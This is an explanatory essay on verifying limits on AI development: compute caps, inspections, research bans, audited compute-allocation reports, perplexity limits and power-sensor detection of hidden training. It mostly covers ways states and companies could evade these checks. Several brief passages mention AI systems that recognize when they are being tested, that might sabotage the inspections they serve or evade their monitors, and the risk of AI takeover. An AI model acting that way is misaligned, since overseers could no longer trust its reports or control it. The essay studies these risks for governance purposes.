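We can test the method on DeepSeek-V3. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), its developers reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Multiplying that by 3,600 seconds per hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip gives 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues cite. An inspector could tell from the number of chips and how long they ran that this run exceeded the cap, without reading any code.

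The value of *r* is uncertain because it depends on the number format and on how busy developers keep the chips. Scher and colleagues assume that developers use 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster, and keep the chips busy half the time. That gives about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, and 1,000 chips then need only 11.7 days. An inspector who assumed the lower rate while the chips ran at the higher one would miss 60 percent of the operations. The draft counts either the raw operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers cannot shrink the total by changing number formats.

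| Capacity in H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at 4 × 10¹⁴ per second | Time according to Scher and colleagues | Their target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 289 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, the targets roughly match the time a cluster would need for one forbidden run, much as the IAEA matches its detection times to the time a state needs to make bomb parts. The largest clusters could break the cap within hours, but they are the hardest to hide. The chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling.

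The clusters in the middle of the table are the problem, because a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s might go undetected and could finish a forbidden run in a month. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data center of around 10,000 H100s. They call the prospects "unclear" at 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million, which is little for a government. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so 1,000 would be at most 1 percent of the smuggled chips.

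Very large declared sites pose a different problem, because a forbidden run would use only a tiny share of their computing. A project with 100,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, enough for more than 1,200 forbidden runs. To rule out even one by adding up the hours, the overseer would have to account for more than 99.9 percent of the year's computing. The plutonium plant that measures its stock to within 1 percent has a milder form of the same difficulty. A looser cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would be much easier to check, since the overseer could leave almost 8 percent unexplained, but it would protect against much less. With the strict cap, inspectors also need a way to tell training apart from everything else the chips do.

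### Layers of checking and their gaps

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides verification into checking that declarations are correct and checking that they are complete, much as nuclear inspectors do. A declaration is incomplete if it omits a data center or jobs run at a known one. The report proposes six layers of verification, each meant to be strong enough to verify compliance by itself.

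Three of the layers use hardware. Security features in the chips could record traces of what the chips ran. Network taps could read the data passing between chips so that it could be compared with the declared job. Power meters and similar sensors could estimate how much work a site did, while a trusted cluster reran samples of the declared jobs. The other layers rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

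Many layers are useful because a cheat has to evade all of them. If each layer had an even chance of missing a violation, and the layers failed independently, all six would miss it only once in 64 times. But they would probably not fail independently. Taps and meters cover only the machines they are attached to, so both would miss a hidden data center. A small, loyal staff would defeat both the whistleblower program and the interviews.

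The layers also differ in how soon they could be ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware layers until research and infrastructure have progressed substantially, whereas the layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation. An overseer starting today would therefore depend mostly on judging who is telling the truth rather than on counting operations.

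Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic in the long run, but they consider only violations that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit in the MIRI draft, so their optimism does not apply to a run that only just exceeds that limit.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put more weight on physical access. Where the technology is immature, inspectors can visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers, because few companies make the chips and developers are getting better at making many separate sites work as one.

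They also propose a physical limit on connections between chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. During training, groups of chips must exchange corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, one full exchange could take 200 gigabytes, whereas a page of text from a finished model takes a few kilobytes. A slow cable therefore lets people use finished models but severely slows a training run that spans many groups. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the code. This is probably the closest to a tripwire of all the checks in the two reports, because an inspector can measure a cable's capacity without knowing how anyone intends to use it.

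It still has gaps. One group of 128 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months without using the slow cable. Smaller groups would help, though they would somewhat hinder people running large models. Researchers have also developed training methods, such as DiLoCo, in which sites train separately and share results only occasionally. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, warns that such advances could seriously challenge limits on large training runs.

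With a good enough method for training across sites, a developer could spread a training run over 63 clusters of 16 H100s. This would be illegal, because the draft treaty treats chips that work together as a single cluster. But an inspector who found one site would see what looked like a cluster too small to need registration.

Some training also looks like ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, which is inference, and the developer then adjusts its weights to favor the successful ones. An inspector who sees mostly inference, with short bursts of other computation, may be looking at a chatbot that gets occasional maintenance or at a new model being trained. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could settle such questions if a state were trying to mislead inspectors, but they think temporary access to the code would help.

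### What inspectors reveal by looking

Giving inspectors access reassures other countries but can endanger the one being inspected. An inspector who reads training code to check an operation count also sees a company's most valuable methods. The data may include medical or classified records. A list of every large cluster's location helps inspectors plan their visits, but it would also help an air force choose targets. Scher and colleagues treat this vulnerability to attack as an advantage, because a state that expects others to disable its chips has less reason to cheat. Other governments may disagree after the bombing of Iran's declared nuclear plants.

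Verification involves a tradeoff between transparency and security. An agreement can work only if one side gets enough access to detect cheating and the other side can tolerate that much access, and there may be no level that meets both conditions. In the inspection game, raising *d*, the chance that an inspection recognizes a violation, usually means showing the inspector more, which makes compliance a greater security risk for honest states too.

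The MIRI draft tries to limit what inspections reveal. Technical staff would see training data only under supervision, the system would log their access, and inspectors could not take storage devices out of the building. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues concede that other countries might find this unfair. This arrangement would also put the fewest human inspectors at the sites where a government could most easily hide a forbidden training run. The technical body would withhold nothing from the United States and China, so any other country that admitted the body's inspectors would be showing its secrets to both.

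Inspecting training code also carries a risk. If the code contains a more efficient method, an inspector who reads it learns how to get a better model out of the same number of operations. The list of approved techniques reduces this risk because developers could use only known methods in the runs that inspectors review, but an inspector who caught someone using an unknown method would still learn it.

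Baker and colleagues hope that sealed devices, which analyze the data and release only the result, can ease the tradeoff. Both sides would have to examine these devices very thoroughly, because a network tap with a hidden flaw would make an excellent spying tool. They also want any remote shutdown of chips to require approval from several parties, so that whoever controls the checking system can't use it against the others. Until the sealed devices exist, checking has to rely on physical access, which exposes more than almost any other method.

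### How a cap can hold and still fail

Even if all of this works and every signatory obeys, the cap could still become ineffective, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a model trained with *C* operations will be as good as one trained with *C* × *g*ᵗ operations at the start.

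Scher and colleagues assume that training efficiency triples each year, a figure from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests of AI models on a common scale and estimates a gain of about sixfold a year. After two years, developers under a fixed cap could match what originally took 9 times as much compute at the threefold rate, or 36 times as much at the sixfold rate.

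A hundredfold gain in training efficiency would defeat the draft treaty's compute limits, even if every inspection until then had found full compliance. That gain would take about two and a half years at the faster rate and a little over four at the slower one. A run of 10²² FLOP, which nobody has to report, would then produce a model as good as one that took 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began. Sixteen H100s, which nobody has to register, could finish that run in about 18 days.

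DeepSeek-V3 is an example of such gains. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that it took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, compared with 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B, an American model that performed about as well or worse, but adds that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. Progress can also come in jumps. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. The overseers would have time to react if the cap became less effective gradually, but they might not if it happened in a jump.

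Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He adds that public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. A treaty cap of 10²⁶ would have allowed all of those models. The MIRI draft's lower cap of 10²⁴ might still forbid them, but if the compute needed falls sixfold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under that cap by the middle of 2029.

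In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because clusters too small to monitor may soon be powerful enough to matter. Another user replied that the word "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more compute. Kaplan still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limiting compute would probably slow progress even if it could not stop it.

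These projections assume that a gain measured on past models also holds for much smaller runs, which may not be true. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. If the largest gains appear only in very large runs, a cap that forbids those runs would lose its effect more slowly than the sixfold figure implies.

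The draft lets the technical body test models from the monitored runs to see how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. Its director-general can lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days. After that, the Executive Council has to agree to keep them lower, and either country can refuse. Choosing a new threshold also requires judging which capabilities are dangerous and how far the methods have advanced, and an outmatched overseer may have to ask the developers.

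Lowering the cap would also mean registering smaller and smaller machines. If the cluster size that requires registration fell to match threefold annual gains, it would drop from 16 H100s to fewer than two within two years. With sixfold gains, it would drop to less than half an H100, close to the capacity of a powerful home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

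### Policing research

To avoid this, they propose banning research that makes training more efficient. The ban would cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run over unmonitored sites, and the development of more efficient AI chips. It would not cover work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. A division of the technical body would interpret the ban's boundaries and revise them as the field changed.

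The ban would therefore protect the inspectors' tests as well as the cap. A slow cable can separate training from inference only while training needs a fast one, and better methods of training over slow cables would end that need.

Limits on compute would slow research even without a ban, but Barnett's estimates suggest that much of it could continue. He listed 36 innovations that went into two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much computing each had taken to develop. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit on total operations at the level OpenAI needed for GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could now perform in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 took almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing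 the same mathematics, though testing them could require many chips at once.

So half of the innovations needed at most half the hardware that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered. The estimates include only published experiments, and failed attempts may have used far more compute. But researchers with few chips would probably learn to use them more carefully. Barnett also found that the compute used for a typical innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and limits on compute would begin to slow research much more than his historical count suggests.

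Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 mechanisms for checking a ban on research, though Scher notes that five of them are not verification in the usual sense. Eight are for uncovering secret projects, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants and sting operations. Twelve apply to organizations that openly do related work, which might have resident auditors, software that monitors employees' computers, or AI systems that read all their code and report only whether it breaks the rules. Another five check what declared chips are doing, and the last three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

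Some of these are still narrow checks. Inspectors could allow chips to run only models on an approved list, and then check whether each model matches the list. They could also test whether new models were improving faster than the treaty should permit. If compute and methods do not change, capability should not either, so an unexplained gain would be a little like plutonium missing from a material balance. But researchers cannot yet predict capability from compute and methods nearly as precisely as a material balance accounts for plutonium, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Scher concludes that such a gain could justify an investigation but could not prove a violation.

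Perhaps the most useful narrow check is to look for unfamiliar methods in the training code at declared data centers. A secret team might discover a better algorithm on a few chips, but it would want a large cluster to exploit it, and the largest clusters would be under inspection. Inspectors would only have to notice that the code contained something new, without finding the team or learning what it wanted. This check fails if the team has a hidden cluster big enough for its purposes, and each gain in efficiency reduces the size of the cluster it needs.

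Most of the other mechanisms do require judgments about conduct. The draft forbids improvements that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and a reviewer can apply that test only by predicting where an idea will lead. Scher admits that such predictions are inherently difficult and leaves it to others to decide exactly which research to ban. Interviews and lie detectors are for judging whether people are honest. Auditors who spend all year in a laboratory will form an opinion of the whole organization, whatever their instructions say. The cap was supposed to make it unnecessary to judge an AI developer's aims, but it would end up depending on close surveillance of the developer's researchers.

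Scher has several answers to this worry. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier of AI, so the surveillance could be narrow. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at large scale takes enough compute to attract attention. Automated systems could do most of the reading and pass only suspicious material to a human. Some of the tools are also already used elsewhere. The American securities regulator, for example, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

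He also expects a legal ban to stop much of the research by itself, because most researchers and investors obey the law. He guesses informally that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If it fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, efficiency would improve by about 20 percent a year instead of sixfold, and the cap would take twenty years to lose the effectiveness it would otherwise lose in two. That would be a great improvement even with imperfect checking. Assuming a proportional slowdown is probably too optimistic, since the remaining researchers would pursue the most promising ideas first and might include a well-funded government team.

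The comparison with home computers is a stronger argument for the ban. If efficiency keeps improving, the alternatives are to monitor a small profession closely, to monitor almost everyone's computers, or to let the cap lapse. Anyone who thinks the cap is worth keeping has a good reason to choose the first. But Scher warns that governments could use the same tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. The precedents are not all encouraging, either. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections that the inspected state cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so.

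The plan also depends on whether humans or AI systems do the research. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, they thought existing AI systems were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. They warned that once such systems existed, a treaty would have to control inference as well as training. By June 2026, Scher expected AI to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. People would object less to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring scientists. But an AI system that does research is easy to copy and has no colleagues who might report it, and a secret project would no longer need to recruit experts who might reveal it. The project would need only chips, which is why Scher ranks undeclared data centers as the hardest problem.

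Inspectors at the declared sites would have to read what the AI systems were working on and decide whether it was forbidden research. They would probably need other AI systems to do the reading. Scher notes that somebody would then have to make sure those systems were competent, could not be tricked, and were not sabotaging the inspection.

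## Limits that AI companies would report on themselves

The MIRI draft needs a treaty, two governments and inspectors inside data centers. Several proposals from 2026 could start with much less. An AI company would limit its own research and publish figures showing that it had kept to the limit, so the company would also produce most of the evidence that it had complied.

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability appears.

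### Accounting for every chip-hour

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has published the most detailed scheme. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much of their computing goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that they let outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this would work.

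The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the GPU-hours used (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour), the type of chip, the time and who started the job. For research jobs, the log also includes the code, the data, and links to any AI agent that launched the job and any agents the job launched. For customers' requests, it includes the model, the amount of text processed and usually the transcript. Some customers do not allow the company to keep transcripts, so the auditor would have much less to read about their requests.

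The company then converts its chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s, and adds up the hours. AI classifiers and staff sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities. The company also estimates how much of its hardware stood idle.

Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the shares, the method behind them, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that an outside auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities research. These are chosen at random, and projects that used more computing are more likely to be chosen. The auditor verifies the whole report.

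Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an imaginary company:

| Use of computing | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows both count as capabilities work, whose share of the total falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. On the project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. They mean AI systems building better AI systems faster and faster. They call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan, which they published quickly because they consider the matter urgent.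 They also think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's international agreement.

Lifland explains why the cap should cover research as well as large training runs. A company that only postpones its runs will keep discovering better methods. Somebody could steal those methods before the next run, and capability may jump when that run goes ahead. Limiting the computing power available for experiments slows the discoveries, but it leaves the company with plenty of chips that it could return to research as soon as the cap ended.

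A cap on a percentage also lets the absolute amount grow. If the imaginary company quadrupled its stock of chips under a 15 percent cap, it could do almost as much capabilities research as it did at 66 percent.

### Deciding what counts as capabilities research

A meter can count chip-hours, but someone has to decide what each job was for. Dean and Larsen count any computing that improves capabilities, even if it also makes AI safer. That includes experiments on algorithms, generating or filtering training data, training stronger models, and running existing models to help with any of this. They concede that this category is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases.

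Suppose a team trains a model to detect mistakes in its own reasoning. The model becomes more honest about the limits of its knowledge and better at mathematics. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, this is capabilities research. The team could sincerely describe it as safety research, and an auditor who wanted to object would have to predict what the work would lead to. Reviewers under MIRI's research ban would face the same problem.

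In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set out what a workable definition has to do. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies adjust or relabel their work to escape it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. They point out that a very simple definition, counting everything an AI company does, meets all these requirements. They would rather leave some work out, because companies could then use the rest of their computing to improve safety, and because public access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

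That choice creates the need for judgment. Westover and Sheffield accept that no definition will track what really improves capabilities, and they prefer counting some harmless work as capabilities research to missing work that does improve capabilities. They suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development if auditors struggle. Dropping each exemption would make the check easier to apply, but the cap would match less closely what people want to limit.

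They also treat activities that need little computing as negligible. This is sensible for an auditor with limited time, but Barnett found that many important innovations took little computing to develop. A cap would slow such work mainly by making the ideas harder to test at scale.

Pressure on the definition would grow once something depended on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down when people start using them for control. For example, waiting times may be a fair sign of how well a hospital is run until managers' bonuses depend on them. Staff then find reasons to start the clock later, which shortens the recorded waits without improving care.

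The same could happen to the research shares a company reports, without anyone lying. Suppose 12 percent of a company's computing goes to borderline projects, and before the cap its staff label half of them capabilities research. After the cap, every team knows this label makes chips harder to get, and staff apply it to only a quarter. The reported share of capabilities research falls by 3 points, a fifth of the allowance, though no project has changed.

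Lifland and colleagues had earlier suggested a way around the definition. Companies would have to use at least a set share of their computing for customers, for example 70 percent, and at least another share for safety research, for example 25 percent. Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and results from the safety research, with limited exceptions, rather than judge whether the research was really about safety. A company has little reason to hide a valuable new method in work that its competitors will read, and outsiders could easily notice an egregious case.

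A publication requirement is a better tripwire than the cap, because an auditor can recognize an unpublished project without understanding it. But some safety research also improves capabilities, and publishing it would spread those improvements to everyone, including developers under no limit. Somebody would also have to grant the exceptions.

### How much error a cap can absorb

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to get around the method. They worry most about two of the seven kinds of attack they list. A company might get capabilities work done on computers outside its own accounts, or it might misclassify work on its own computers. A company could do either without explicit deception, so Dean and Larsen want the reports to state specifically that it is doing neither.

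They argue that with additional auditing measures, "we could limit error to ~6%", even under significant pressure. Stated this briefly, the claim can be read in two ways, and the difference matters a great deal for a 15 percent cap.

The 6 percent could be a share of all the company's computing. A company that reported 15 percent might then be using up to 21 percent for capabilities research, which is 40 percent more than the cap allows. To be sure of staying within the cap, it would have to report no more than 9 percent.

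It could instead be a relative error in the reported figure. Six percent of 15 is 0.9, so the true share would be at most 15.9 percent, and the overseer could mostly ignore the difference.

For a company with 100,000 H100s, the first reading leaves 6,000 chips in doubt and the second leaves 900. At the rate used earlier, 6,000 chips running all year would perform about 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly three quarters of the 10²⁶ that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. The 900 chips would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁵. Anyone writing the cap into law would need to specify which kind of error the auditors were promising to limit.

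Even the larger error would do less damage here than under the MIRI draft. One hidden run above the treaty's threshold is a complete failure of the treaty, whereas the harm from exceeding a cap on research grows with the excess. If the imaginary company fell from 66 percent to 21 percent rather than to 15, it would have cut its capabilities computing by 68 percent instead of 77. Overseers who want more time could accept that. The 6 percent is still only an estimate for a system that nobody had built when Dean and Larsen wrote.

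The random sample shows where the error would probably come from. If a fraction *f* of the computing in the sampled pool is really capabilities research, the chance that a draw of 30 projects contains none of it is about

(1 − *f*)³⁰.

When *f* is 10 percent, the chance of avoiding the sample is 4 percent. When *f* is 2 percent, the chance is 55 percent, but with a new sample every two weeks, the chance of avoiding every sample for a year is about 1 in 7 million. If a company hid 6 percentage points of capabilities research inside the 11 percent allotted to other research in the paced example, about 16 of the 30 projects in a typical sample would be mislabeled.

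So a company would be very unlikely to escape by luck. But as with sampling small pieces of a training run, checking randomly chosen projects helps only if the auditor can recognize a mislabeled one, and the company writes the project descriptions itself. The auditor could also read the code, but would need to understand it nearly as well as the people who wrote it.

The sample also covers only the computing that the company has declared. Like the nuclear inspectors, Lifland distinguishes between checking that the visible computing went where the company claims and checking that none is hidden. A company has fewer places to hide chips than a state does, since it usually must buy or rent them from other firms that keep their own accounts. But an auditor who sees only the company's log cannot rule out hidden chips.

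Dean and Larsen rely partly on the law. They propose that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and later in financial disclosures or under regulations with real penalties for false statements. They expect a chief executive and board who are liable for the figures to check them carefully. This would help against careless classification and staff who mislead their managers. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that executives could still lie and that a group inside the company could deceive its leaders.

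Some companies already report slowing down, but outsiders have little means of confirming it. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks in November. An audited log could show competitors that the chips really had been used for something else. That evidence may be worth more than the cap itself if each company will slow down only when it believes the others are slowing down too.

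As a first step, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its computing, along with figures on how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee its AI agents. For now, the public has to rely on Anthropic's own account, but the company plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside it with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

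### Limiting how well a model predicts text

A second proposal would avoid sorting jobs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Testers give it text that it did not see in training and look at the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ that it assigned to the tokens that really came next. Then

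log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Researchers also call this score the pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted lines to the scores of OpenAI's models since 2022. The scores fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would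 take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

Pachocki suggests that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until people can better understand and monitor what AI does. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's essay *People must remain in control of the future*. In their version, the limits concern how capable AI may become relative to people, and could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin notes that the essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

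Under this plan, a numerical tripwire such as 0.70 would only determine when somebody has to judge whether people can still monitor the models and whether a company's safeguards are good enough.

The number is also hard for an outsider to reproduce. Cotra and Denain report that OpenAI's test text comes from its own private code, and other companies use other texts. Faisal says that, for this reason, Kaplan warned against comparing the heights of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves and thought only their shapes were comparable. Pachocki himself lists comparison between companies as a difficulty. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test for everyone.

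A shared test would not resolve Kaplan's main objection. Perplexity measures a model after the first stage of training, so it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes later. Faisal gives the figures Kaplan used. The OpenAI models GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 reached a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137.

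A limit at 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that a low loss shows that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but a high loss does not show that the model lacks it. An overseer enforcing a limit needs assurance that a model lacks the ability.

Kaplan works for one of OpenAI's competitors, and outsiders cannot easily recalculate scores on Anthropic's internal index. But the losses are OpenAI's own, and a gap of 22 points between two models with the same loss is probably too large for the choice of index to explain. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

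A limit would also give companies a reason to make their scores look worse. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's essay, explains that a company could raise a model's loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Companies normally tune their models to do well on tests, so experience with ordinary benchmarks is little help in catching a company that wants its model to do badly.

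Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token containing one. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite, however capable the model is otherwise. Anyone would notice that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones.

To catch those, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. Even then, they might not be able to tell what counts as cheating. A company could have good engineering reasons to change how it splits text into tokens, or to train its models to do something other than predict the next token, but either change would also raise its score. Auditors would have to judge the company's motives.

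The limit could also change companies' behavior for the worse. Before any limit, perplexity tracked capability fairly well because companies made much of their progress by improving the first stage of training. If a limit stopped progress at that stage, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and capability would rise while accurately reported perplexity stayed the same. Kaplan thinks progress through reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of models behaving in ways nobody intended. According to the Chinese report, Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

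Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit, although they prefer their own scheme. They argue that a number is harder to game than a company's written case that its model is safe, and that a third party could notice the worst abuses and improve the rule. But they doubt the limit would be enough, because they think existing models may already predict text well enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build even better systems despite the limit.

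Kaplan would keep perplexity as one measure among several. According to Faisal, Kaplan also wants companies to track capability after all training is complete, to test whether models can evade the systems that monitor them, and to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. These measures are closer than perplexity to what people worry about, but it is harder to say in advance what result should count as a breach.

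Kaplan also links them to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies wait a set number of days before doing AI research with a new model that advances the frontier. Lifland points out that to check this, an auditor would need to know that none of the company's internal jobs was running the new model, and that nobody was using a customer account to do the company's research. That again requires an account of all the computing. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates the compute cap about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and a combination of the two as best.

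Lifland and colleagues describe all such limits as imperfect proxies for the risk that people want to reduce. Ideally, they would have independent assessors estimate that risk directly and the government set a maximum, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, or about 11 percent over a year. They admit that such estimates are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them, so they would begin with limits on computing, as a step toward judging a company's overall conduct.

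METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has already tried to assess how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its assessors had a high level of access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR was able to publish its broadest conclusions about risk and disclose which findings depended on redacted material. Much of that material had more than one plausible interpretation, even to those who saw it, and anyone who hasn't seen it has to trust METR's interpretation.

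## A rule against training, checked by power sensors and repeated computation

A rule that lets chips run approved models but not train new ones would spare inspectors most of the judgments that a cap on research requires. Dean and Larsen need someone to classify every job on a company's chips. Article IX of the draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would put resident auditors in organizations whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted research. Under a rule against training, inspectors would only have to establish whether the chips are changing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The rule would apply whether the training was meant to help cure a disease, make the model safer or win a war.

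The rule also stays effective for longer than a cap on compute. The MIRI draft's threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally good models with fewer operations. If all training is banned, a more efficient run still breaks the rule, although inspectors have less time to notice a shorter run.

Someone still has to judge which models to approve, and the rule would allow an approved model to become more useful as long as its weights stay the same. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes capability as moving to the deployment stage, for example when developers let a model compute for longer on each problem or build software that turns it into an agent. The rule would also allow an approved model to spend all day designing better training methods for use after the agreement ended.

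Most chips that run AI can also train it, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research points out, so inspectors cannot enforce the rule just by looking at the hardware. But training involves extra steps that affect how much electricity the chip draws from moment to moment. When a model answers a question, data passes through it in one direction. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the model's errors, and then an update that changes the weights.

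### Reading the power cable

The easiest way to look for training is to use measurements that the chips already take. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine of them, including power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. This does not slow the chip down or reveal the operator's code. However, the operator's software reports the readings, so a dishonest operator could invent them or replay old ones.

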